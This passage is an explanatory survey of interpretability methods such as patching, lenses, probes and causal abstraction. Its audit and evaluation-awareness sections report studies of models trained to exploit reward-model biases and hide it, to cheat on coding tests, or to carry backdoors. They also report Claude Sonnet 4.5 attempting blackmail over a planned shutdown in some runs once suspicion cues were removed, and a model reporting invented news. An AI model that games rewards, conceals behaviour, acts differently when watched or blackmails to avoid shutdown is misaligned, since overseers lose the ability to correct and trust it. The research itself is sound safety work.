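A removal of 100 percent means that the average gap between the names falls to zero. Replacing one direction in the MLP activations removed almost half the gap, although replacing all the activations had no useful effect. Without the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, this direction lost most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, which supports the view that the model uses it.

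In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural variation often includes components that later layers ignore, so even a good direction may have a disconnected part. They applied the test to the toy network's third coordinate, which everyone agrees is the right one. Removing its disconnected part reduced the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject that coordinate.

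That calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as a patch along a direction requires, the output is again 5. But the same is true of the misleading direction, because the network has only one output and the connected part of either direction therefore points the same way. The toy network illustrates how a dormant pathway can work, but it can't be used to check whether this test detects one. Makelov and colleagues say that the network's division into faithful, disconnected and dormant directions is artificial, because rotating the hidden coordinates would exchange their roles.

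The reply's objections to the real examples are stronger. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of answers, which they consider a failure to find relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so a component that removes half the gap matters even if it rarely flips the answer. The table is compatible with both positions, but the low flip rate makes this a less dramatic example of a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had also run a second experiment, on factual recall, in which they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may work only for that pair.

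Later work treats the underlying problem as real, though researchers still dispute how often it occurs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce states outside the model's natural distribution. Some of these changes are harmless, but others can activate hidden pathways. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that even an edit of ordinary size can activate such a pathway, so checking the edit's size is not enough.

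A more useful check is to compare the edit with a whole-state patch at the same site. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than replacing the entire residual stream (140.7 versus 123.6 percent in the table). Other contents of the donor's state may have opposed the change, or the learned direction may have gained some of its effect from a route the model does not normally use. The two totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

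Lens vectors avoid the simplest version of the problem. They are computed from average effects on the output, so no part of them is disconnected from the output on average. A lens swap could still activate a pathway that is dormant in a particular prompt. Holding lens coordinates at their natural values, as in the test that reduced 28 percent to 6 percent, carries less of this risk because it blocks a change instead of introducing a new value.

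## Using traces to debug a model

A trace contains thousands of details, and most have nothing to do with the fault. Comparing a failure with a near-identical success rules out many of the irrelevant ones.

### A working procedure

1. Reproduce the fault over several runs, and choose a clear measure of failure, such as whether a forbidden word appears.
2. Pair each failure with a success that is as similar as possible, such as a recording of the same sentence in another tone of voice.
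3. Trace both, using the same probe or lens on the same cells of the grid, and repeat this for many pairs.
4. Find where the traces part, and check how often the pattern seen in failures also occurs in successes.
5. Form a hypothesis that predicts the effect of a specific intervention.
6. Make the intervention, and compare it with a random edit of the same size.
7. Test the repair on new cases, including ones the model already got right.

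The place where the traces part helps to distinguish four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Trace of a failure | Where to look for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| The information never appears | No probe or lens finds it at any layer | The input, or the part of the model that encodes it |
| The information appears but the model does not use it | It is readable in late layers but barely affects the answer | The layers that should read it |
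| Something overrides the information | The right answer leads, then a rival overtakes it | The layers that raise the rival |
| The answer is right internally but badly expressed | The right answer is settled, but the output differs | The answer format, or the final choice of words |

Real faults often fit more than one row. The first row is the hardest to establish, because one lens or probe may miss information that is there.

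### Tone of voice, lost or ignored

In an audio-language model, an audio encoder processes speech and an adapter passes the result to a language model. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested four of these models on recordings in which the same speaker says the same or nearly the same words as a question or a statement, or with different emotions, so only the tone can reveal the right answer.

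Researchers trained probes on the encoder and adapter to find out whether the speaker's tone reaches the language model. On VESUS, an emotional speech dataset, the probes were about 70 percent accurate at the adapter in three models. In Phi-4-multimodal they never exceeded 52 percent at any depth, which was below the score for the same encoder with random weights, so the information about tone never appeared in that model's encoder or adapter.

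Peng and Nuchged make the same diagnosis for Phi-4 on another dataset, CREMA-D, but the evidence is mixed. A probe on the language model's late hidden states still recovered 0.93 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four emotions, so a good deal of the information had reached those layers.

They then measured how much of the available information the answers used. Each model answered from the transcript alone, from the recording, and from a transcript with the tone stated in words:

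share used = (recording − transcript) / (stated tone − transcript)

If these three conditions score 0.35 for the recording, 0.20 for the transcript and 0.70 for the stated tone, the share is 0.15/0.50, or 30 percent. These are the actual percentages:

| Model | Question or statement | CREMA-D | VESUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36 | 48 | 24 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31 | 23 | 16 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 30 | 92 | 43 |
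| DeSTA2.5 | 0 | – | 59 |

The result for DeSTA2.5 on CREMA-D is missing because the model had trained on that dataset. In seven of the 11 combinations, Peng and Nuchged conclude that the model represents the tone but underuses it. In the most extreme case, a linear probe could perfectly separate DeSTA2.5's hidden states for questions and statements, yet the model answered "statement" for every recording. The evidence is weaker for Audio-Flamingo-3 on the same task, where the probe recovered only 0.23 bits out of 1, with a margin of error of 0.28.

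Some of these models may have a poor cut-off instead of an unused signal. Suppose the score for "question" minus the score for "statement" is −1 for every question and −3 for every statement. The AUROC is then 1, but the model always answers "statement". For DeSTA2.5 on VESUS, the lens worked best at layer 32 of 32, where its scores are the model's own output scores. The tone had affected those scores, so this case is closer to a poor cut-off than to an unused signal.

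Peng and Nuchged also steered the models at the layer where the lens worked best, by adding the average difference between two tones. This moved the answer scores in the intended direction in all 18 combinations of model and contrast. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry CREMA-D recordings that the model labelled as angry rose from 37 to 100 percent. But a model that labels every recording as angry would also score 100 percent, and strong steering also switched the model's label for some recordings of the opposite class. Peng and Nuchged accept that the edit biases the answer without selectively correcting it.

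The push also worked for emotions that Phi-4 barely encodes, so its success does not show that a model encoded a signal but failed to use it. A repair would have to widen the gap between angry and neutral recordings, rather than move both towards "angry".

### Telling a model not to use a word

An instruction can also reach a model but have too little effect. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. The study is a good example of matching failures with successes.

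Rana first measured how likely the model was to say each word without the instruction. The forbidden word appeared in 5 percent of sampled answers when this probability was below 0.2, and in 44 percent when it was 0.8 or higher. Comparing all failures with all successes would therefore mostly compare likely words with less likely ones, so Rana compared cases with similar starting probabilities.

For the most tempting words, the logit lens traces for failures and successes were nearly identical without the instruction, ending at a probability of 0.94 in failures and 0.93 in successes. With the instruction, the final probabilities were 0.86 and 0.22, and the traces diverged only in the last six of 28 layers. The word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell in successes, while it kept rising in failures. Part of this gap is expected, because a failure by definition ends with a high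 probability for the word.

For patching, Rana copied the final position's state from the run without the instruction into the run with it. In successful cases, this raised the word's probability by at most 0.07 at layer 25, 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. The method guarantees the last figure, since layer 27 is the top layer (Rana counts from 0). The small effect at layer 25 is more informative. After that patch, the last two layers could still attend to the instruction elsewhere in the prompt, and they suppressed the word almost as well as before, so most of the suppression seems to happen in those two layers.

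Priming, in which naming a word makes the model more likely to use it, is a popular explanation for these failures but accounts for a minority of them at most. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27 percent of failures, compared with 13 percent of successes. In the other failures, it lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it.

The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures, but also in 93 percent of successes. This attention pattern had seemed to support the priming explanation more strongly because the first version of the paper measured only the failures. That version also contained errors in the lens and patching code, and Rana reran every experiment for the corrected version. Two of the new checks are worth copying: the logit lens at the last layer should reproduce the model's output exactly, and a patch that replaces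 nothing should change nothing.

Rana suggests avoiding the forbidden word, for instance by ruling out a whole category, but did not test this fix, so the study only diagnoses the problem.

### Truthful answers that lose their lead

Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, looks for truthful answers that lead in some layers and lose by the end. The method uses the logit lens to score each candidate answer at every layer, averaging the log probabilities of its tokens. When several answers compete in different ways across the layers, it looks for the layer with the highest value of

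sharpness = (lead of the top answer) / (entropy + 0.1)

where the entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates. In one question for Qwen3-14B, the truthful answer led until the final layer, where "21 years old" overtook it. TRACE chose layer 31 and returned the truthful answer.

For simpler contests, TRACE has two other rules. In nine of the 15 models tested, it can combine the final scores with a summary of several layers, or push them away from that summary. In the other six, it can go back to the layer 0 scores if the final layer's confidence is low. Accuracy rose in all 45 combinations of model and benchmark, by 12.3 points on average and by up to 47.2.

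These gains are weak evidence that the models encoded the right answer and then overrode it. At layer 0 each state contains only the current token, so scores there can reflect which words tend to occur together but not whether an answer fits the question. Two of the three benchmarks come from HaluEval, which supplies one right and one false answer per item. If Ranade used these pairs as supplied, every correction for the six models on those benchmarks came from layer 0, because TRACE always treats two-answer contests as simple. The models' accuracy still rose by 2 to 30 points, so the right and false answers probably differ in wording, which a text-only baseline would test.

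One of Ranade's examples raises another doubt. As the paper describes it, the question is whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both based on tequila. The paper counts "yes" as truthful, and "yes" leads until the final layers switch to "not both drinks". But a gin and tonic is made with gin, so the late layers seem to have corrected a mistake.

TRACE rescores answers without changing any hidden state, so it does not test what caused the switch. It also needs a list of candidate answers, which chatbot users do not provide.

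### Knowing the answer and saying something else

In a clear example of the fourth fault, a model would settle on "yellow" and then print the wrong letter. Davide and Collovà (2026) describe a similar case in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, though it could also count as an override. They planted falsehoods about 25 facts in prompts for Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained on Italian and English. When a prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, the model accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for only one to four of them.

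In 25 cases, the model repeated the falsehood while the Jacobian lens still ranked the true answer highly. Projecting out the falsehood's lens vector restored the true answer in 11 of them. Projecting out a random direction, an unrelated word's vector or the true answer's vector restored it in none.

The false answer's direction therefore matters, but it is less clear that the model was suppressing the true answer. Removing a word's direction makes the model less likely to output that word, and the true answer may have been the next most likely one. Running the same edit in cases where the lens did not show the true answer would help distinguish these explanations.

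Davide and Collovà also trained a probe for truth, which was 77 percent accurate at layer 10. Projecting out its direction restored no answers, which they take as evidence that information a probe can detect need not control the output. But removing information about the truth is unlikely to restore true answers, whether or not the model used that information.

### Auditing with the Jacobian lens

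In an audit, a researcher looks for a fault without knowing what it is. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the Jacobian lens to two models trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without this training, and the logit lens did not show them in the trained model.

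This result is striking, but Gurnee and colleagues counted two words they already knew were relevant. An auditor who didn't know this would have to pick them out from more ordinary words such as "assistant", "bot" and "prompt".

The other model had learned to cheat on coding tests. When the researchers made it begin its replies to ordinary coding requests with "I", the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". These words already appeared after the model had trained on documents describing such cheating, before it had practised any, so they may partly reflect the content of the documents.

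Control models can help with this problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. By checking these controls, they ruled out two results that had looked like detections in comparison with the original model.

Gurnee and colleagues also found signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected a test without saying so. In a scenario that gives an AI assistant the chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt. The researchers then removed the lens vectors for these and related words:

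| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The model still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds, so suspicion of a test was not its only reason for behaving well.

An outside reviewer whom Anthropic invited to comment on the paper considers the lens more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. In the blackmail experiment, for example, removing the vector for "fake" may change the model's behavior only because it stops the model from writing that the scenario is fake. In that case, the experiment would provide little evidence about unspoken suspicion.

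In another audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, ignored them and reported invented news instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" inside the search results, which suggests that the model took them for a prompt injection, an explanation that a reader of the transcript might not have thought of.

The reviewer's view seems right about word lists on their own. The lens can also supply the vectors for a stronger test, as in the experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant", but in that experiment the intervention provided the confirmation.

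### A test with known answers

A detector of a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being evaluated is hard to check, because nobody knows when the model is suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 percent of evaluations when asked afterwards, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognised an evaluation, but not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. When they told the model that it was not in an evaluation, it printed the symbol less than 1 percent of the time on nearly every dataset.

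They then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states before the model printed it, using methods built on the original model. These are the median AUROCs across four benchmarks, at the position just before the model starts to reason:

| Method | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best of 22 Jacobian lens readouts | 0.717 |
| Anthropic's Jacobian lens readout | 0.531 |
| Best of ten probes | 0.661 |
| Best activation oracle readout | 0.632 |

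An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. None of the methods is reliable, and the best figures are probably somewhat too high because the researchers chose them after seeing the scores. The best lens readout ranged from 0.821 on ordinary conversations to 0.516 on the Triggers benchmark. On a third benchmark, a prompt's first word ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so good scores there are weak evidence that a method works.

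These results do not directly contradict the blackmail experiment. The symbol mostly tracked signs of an exam question, such as a fixed answer format. It was slightly negatively correlated with the original model's stated suspicions about a user's intentions, which are closer to what the blackmail scenario provokes. A lens that detects suspicion of a trap could therefore do badly on this test.

### When results do not transfer

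A repair that works on one model may do nothing for another. DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced to make answers more factual, assumes that facts emerge in the later layers. It scores each plausible token by dividing its final probability by its probability at an earlier layer. Suppose the right token rises from 0.05 to 0.3 between those layers, and the wrong token rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Their scores are 6 and 2, so the right token ranks first. If both tokens were at 0.001 at the earlier layer, their scores would be 300 and 400, and the wrong token would rank first, as it would without DoLa.

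Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models. These are the accuracies for five of them on two factuality benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | TruthfulQA, normal | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, normal | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
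| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

The original study used only Llama 1 models. The new figures use the best settings from a search on each model, so they should favour DoLa, yet most models gained little or nothing. Under the logit lens, the probabilities of right and wrong answers in these models both stayed near zero and then rose at the same layer, as in the second calculation above. An early layer's predictions therefore do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which may explain the small gains.

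Traces of deliberately trained models have a similar problem. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each show one of three harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with steering, activation oracles and both lenses.

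Detection still varied widely. The training method that made one quirk easiest to detect was often not the easiest for another, and changing the base model sometimes changed the ranking of methods too. Mixing unrelated text into the training data should make a quirk harder to find, but in eight comparisons with the oracles it did so in only two and had the opposite effect in two. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation.

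Quirks were hardest to find in models that had learned them from another model's ordinary replies. The oracles identified the quirk 16 percent of the time in these models, compared with 41 percent in models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of typical training texts leaves extra traces, and that ordinary replies do not pass these on. Their models have only about a billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for larger ones. Still, "reward" and "bias" may have been easy to find in one specially trained model partly because of how its developers trained it, and a fault that arises in ordinary training could be much harder to see.

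## What makes a trace a causal account

It is common to say that a model decides something at a certain layer when the only evidence is that a probe can read it there. Stronger claims need other tests. This table orders the claims roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Test | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The information is decodable | A probe predicts it on new texts, and does better than a classifier that uses only the words | The model may not use it |
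| Changing it changes the output | A patch or push moves the output as predicted, and a random edit of the same size does not | The edit may open a route that ordinary runs never use |
| Removing it breaks the behaviour | Erasing it does more harm than erasing random directions | The erasure may destroy other information too |
| The input's effect passes through it | The researcher changes the input but holds this state at its old value, and the output barely moves | The state may carry several things at once |
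| The effect is specific to the concept | A swap changes the answers that depend on the concept and leaves others alone | The result may hold only for these prompts |
| The result holds on new inputs | The same edit works with new words, topics and templates | The mechanism may still be unknown |
| The steps that write and read it are known | Cutting a particular connection has the predicted effect | There may be other routes |

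The fourth row is a test of mediation. Suppose that swapping the colours in the corn prompt lowers the logit of A minus the logit of B from 3 to −2. When the researcher makes the same swap but holds one hidden state at its original value, the difference falls only to 2. Holding that state fixed reduces the drop from 5 points to 1, so the state mediates most of the effect.

Most studies provide evidence for only the earlier rows of the table. The patch that made Qwen3-4B resist injected instructions supports the second row. Swapping "spider" for "ant" also gives some support to the fifth.

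The order is only a rough guide, since a state can pass a later test and fail an earlier one. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in a vision transformer trained to count shapes. They copied the state at one shape in a two-shape image to the same place in an image that contained only that shape. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although a probe predicted the count poorly from such states. In the last layers, the probe was over 90 percent accurate, but copying the state did not change the answer.

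The mismatch may be smaller than it looks. The probe had to distinguish ten counts, while the patch only had to move the answer between 1 and 2, so a probe trained on those two counts would be a fairer comparison. The model also answers from a separate summary token, so the top-layer states at the shapes cannot affect the answer.

### Three readable signals in a bracket model

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) chose a task in which they could compute every relevant quantity exactly. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on balanced bracket sequences such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to identify the most recent bracket still open, called the top of the stack. Two other quantities describe the nesting. Depth is the number of brackets still open, which runs 1,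 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in ([{}]), and distance measures how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs.

All three were decodable. A probe identified the top of the stack perfectly, while the predictions for depth and distance had correlations of 0.67 and 0.35 with the true values. The researchers then intervened and measured accuracy on brackets at least ten positions from their partner:

| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
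|---|---|
| Block attention to the top of the stack | −0.967 |
| Block attention to a random token | −0.014 |
| Remove 2 distance directions | 0.000 |
| Remove 2 random directions | −0.197 |
| Remove 8 distance directions | −0.015 |
| Remove 8 random directions | −0.485 |

The attention results come from models trained on harder sequences. Removing the depth directions from those models did not hurt their performance either. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models causally use only the top of the stack.

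The appendix makes this conclusion doubtful. When the researchers removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys of the second layer's head, attention to the right bracket, which had been nearly 1, fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. The head therefore seems to use these directions to find the bracket, though the appendix gives no random control for this edit. Timing could explain the difference between the two results. The probes read the final layer's output, and if the researchers also removed the directions there, they did so after the head had attended to the bracket.

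The table also compares different kinds of edit. Removing the top-of-stack direction from the hidden state did much less damage than blocking attention. So even the signal everyone agrees the model needs looks fairly unimportant under the edit the researchers used for depth and distance. To show that the signals play different roles, a study would have to apply the same edit to each, at a layer where the model could still use them.

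The evidence for the attention step is much better. Patching the closing bracket's position recovered none of the right answers before the second layer's attention and all of them afterwards. Sharma and colleagues point out that the architecture guarantees the full recovery. But the lack of recovery before that step is informative, and together with the blocking test it identifies one connection that the model needs.

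### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction extends these tests from one piece of information to a proposed algorithm. The researcher writes down the steps the model might follow and links each step to a part of the hidden state. Changing that part should have the same effect on the model as changing the step has on the algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of symbols, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. For example, AA BB and AB CD give "yes", and AA BC gives "no". A natural algorithm computes two intermediate values, P and Q. P is 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it does not, and Q is defined the same way for the second pair. The answer is "yes" if P = Q.

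An invented network has the hidden state h = (P + Q, P − Q) and answers "yes" if the first coordinate is larger in absolute value. It always answers correctly, even though neither coordinate holds P or Q.

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input while giving one step the value it has for another input, the donor. Take AA BB, where P and Q are both 1, and the donor AB CD, where both are −1. With P from the donor, the algorithm has P = −1 and Q = 1, so its answer changes to "no". This makes a good test because both original answers are "yes". In the network, the two states are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and there are several ways to try the same thing:

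| Edit | New state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the donor's whole state | (−2, 0) | yes |
| Copy the donor's first coordinate | (−2, 0) | yes |
| Copy the donor's second coordinate | (2, 0) | yes |
| Patch along the direction (1, 1) | (0, −2) | no |

Only the last edit matches the algorithm, because a state's projection onto (1, 1) depends on P and not on Q.

Interchange accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the edited network gives the algorithm's answer. Each input has one of four combinations of P and Q, so there are 16 kinds of pair. Patching along (1, 1) gives the right answer for all 16. Copying the first coordinate scores 8 out of 16, counting ties as half right, which is no better than guessing. In half of the 16 kinds, the donor has the same value of P, so the unedited network would also give the right answer. High interchange accuracy is therefore stronger evidence when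 the test pairs are ones in which the answer should change.

In a real network nobody knows the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds it by training. It rotates the hidden state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back:

new state = R⁻¹(D R h_donor + (I − D) R h)

R is the rotation, and D is a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. For many pairs of inputs, the researcher works out the algorithm's answer and adjusts R to make the edited model more likely to produce that answer. The model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures interchange accuracy on new pairs.

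According to Geiger and colleagues, earlier work with a network trained on the matching task found that no set of individual neurons fitted the algorithm, but a rotation was enough. They also discuss the criterion that a state should be able to represent something wrongly, which few experiments test. If the model wrongly answers "no" to AB CD, the direction for P or Q should show that the model mistook one of the pairs for a match. Researchers often keep only inputs that the model gets right, so they never look at such cases.

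Even exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each step is represented (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026).

### When the map does the work

DAS normally restricts the map to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it, which makes causal abstraction empty. The main assumptions are that, at each layer, every input has its own hidden state and every output can be produced by some state. Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify both inputs from their states, compute the algorithm's answer, and send the edited state to one that produces this answer. The researcher then credits the model with computation that the map does.

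The theorem shows only that such maps exist, but the researchers also managed to train them. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy reached 100 percent even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With rotations, it came close to 100 percent only in the trained model, and it roughly followed the model's performance during training.

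One reply is to allow only linear maps, on the grounds that models mostly store concepts as directions. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map. But researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to find one. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in their own experiments but admit that they cannot justify this formally.

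A better reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. When the test sentences contained names that were absent from training, the flexible map's accuracy was low, so it had probably learned something about particular names. The theorem does not guarantee that a map will generalise. Running the same search on a network with random weights is also a useful baseline, much like shuffling the labels for a probe.

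Even linear maps can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tried to align a language model with the absurd rule that a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are". The model shows no sign of following this rule. It continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with a singular verb. Yet they found a linear map that let them push the verb towards the plural by swapping the subject's gender.

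Suppose, for example, that one coordinate, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman and has no effect on the verb. Another, n, is −3 for both, and the model says "are" only if n is positive. The map can describe the state by g and z = n − 4g. For the man, z = −3 + 4 = 1. Replacing g with the woman's value while keeping z at 1 gives n = 1 + 4 = 5, so the model says "are". Although the model ignores g, changing g in this map also changes n, which the model uses. This resembles the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described, but here the direction that controls the verb is one the model uses in ordinary runs.

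The second case is more worrying because the proposed algorithm was plausible. Llama-3.1-8B can add two-digit numbers, and it might keep a signal for carrying the one. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and the donor 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry signal with the donor's should change the answer to 81. Rotations alone could not reliably find such a signal, but adding a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates gave high accuracy.

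But when the researchers removed those two dimensions from the model, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, and removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1. They could also link the same carry signal to adding or subtracting numbers other than 10. This second check is worth copying in other studies, because high interchange accuracy is weak evidence that a model follows an algorithm if the method can also align the model with one it clearly does not follow.

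### Redundant copies and self-repair

The removal test also has a weakness, which the researchers acknowledge in the addition experiment. The model might still work without a signal it normally uses, either because it has another copy, as in the earlier example of two heads that both carry the name "Mary", or because later layers compensate for the loss.

Sharma and colleagues also trained their small transformer on sentences instead of brackets, from four different random starting points. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced three of the models to chance accuracy. The fourth had a second copy of the information, carried through the first layer, and failed only when the researchers blocked both routes.

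*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a larger effect in ten transformers that sort sequences. Removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them all at once lowered it by 43.8. In one model, accuracy rose by half a point on average when one component was removed, and fell from 73 percent to zero when all of them were. The paper treats the 14-fold difference between 3.1 and 43.8 as confirmation of redundancy. But part of that difference would exist without redundancy, because removing several components should do more harm than removing one. Comparing the joint drop with the sum of the separate drops would be fairer.

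Removing components in groups is the obvious remedy, but there are too many groups to try. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) narrows the search by first removing the main components and then testing each remaining one again:

backup score = effect of removing it after the main components − effect of removing it alone

If removing a backup head alone changes the logits by 0.1, and removing it once the main head is gone changes them by 2.5, its score is 2.4. An irrelevant head has little effect either way and scores about 0. The subtraction also keeps heads that already mattered with the main head in place from counting as backups.

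Removing a component can also change what later layers do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer's output, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and might have explained the effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation, or self-repair, for single attention heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens. If a head adds 2 to a logit directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, the model has repaired 1.5. The model partly repaired the loss of many heads.

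Repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layers above them. The final normalisation probably explains part of this. Suppose the state is (4, 3), the first coordinate favours the right answer, and a head supplied 2 of the 4. Normalisation divides the state by its length, 5, so the first coordinate becomes 0.8. Without the head, the state is (2, 3) and its length is about 3.6, so the first coordinate becomes 0.55. It would have been 0.4 if the length had stayed at 5.

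*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that later components always respond in proportion to any change in their input, rather than switching on in response to damage, as the word "repair" suggests. For example, a later component might always cancel 40 percent of what a head adds. If the head adds 5, the later component subtracts 2, and the net contribution is 3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the output falls by 3 instead of 5. The difference of 2 looks like repair, even though no backup has been activated.

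Removing a quarter, half and three quarters of the head's output can show whether later components compensate in proportion to what is removed or act as a backup that switches on. The compensation should grow steadily if it is proportional, and jump at some point if there is a switch. Removing all of the output cannot distinguish the two, because it gives only one data point. To measure what the head itself contributes, a researcher can also hold the later components at their values from the ordinary run.

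*Causal Interventions* treats the effect of removing a single component as a lower bound on that component's causal role. That is true if the only problem is that other components compensate for the removal. But removal can also exaggerate the component's role by destroying unrelated information or by giving later layers a state they cannot handle.

### States the model never produces

A patch can create an impossible state even when every number in it comes from a real run. Suppose natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that something similar can happen with nearly any shape of natural distribution.

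The paper also builds a small circuit in which editing a state produces the expected answer for the wrong reason. States of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and states of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄), which is 0 for all four. To turn the first B state into an A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and gets (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's value is now 0.5, and since the circuit's other units are at 0, this unit alone changes the output to A. However, the circuit never uses this unit to recognise a real A.

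*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests whether such cases can be spotted by measuring how far the edited state is from natural ones. The experiment planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway stays inactive on every test prompt and becomes active only if an edit pushes a later state beyond its usual range. Switching the pathway off then shows which successful edits depended on it.

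In a task about "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural state failed to identify edits that succeeded through a planted pathway. Its AUROC was 0.21 to 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance. These edits were, if anything, closer to natural states than the genuine successes were.

Liu and Chen instead look at the layers above the edit. They run the edited model again, but keep each later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer. The score is the resulting drop in the logit difference divided by a typical difference. If the logit difference falls from 4 to 1 and a typical difference is 5, the score is 0.6. A high score suggests that the answer depended on unusual activity. The score identified the wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed within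 its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. More elaborate versions helped in some of these cases.

The experiment casts particular doubt on DAS, which searches for whatever edit produces the right answer. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway. In the "he" and "she" task, 81 to 100 percent of its successes got most of their effect from those pathways. Penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced that share to under 5 percent in GPT-2.

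In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one subject-verb test in which the researchers had barred DAS from the directions the model seems to use. The problem therefore seems rare for ordinary patches, but the check would miss unusual combinations of normal values.

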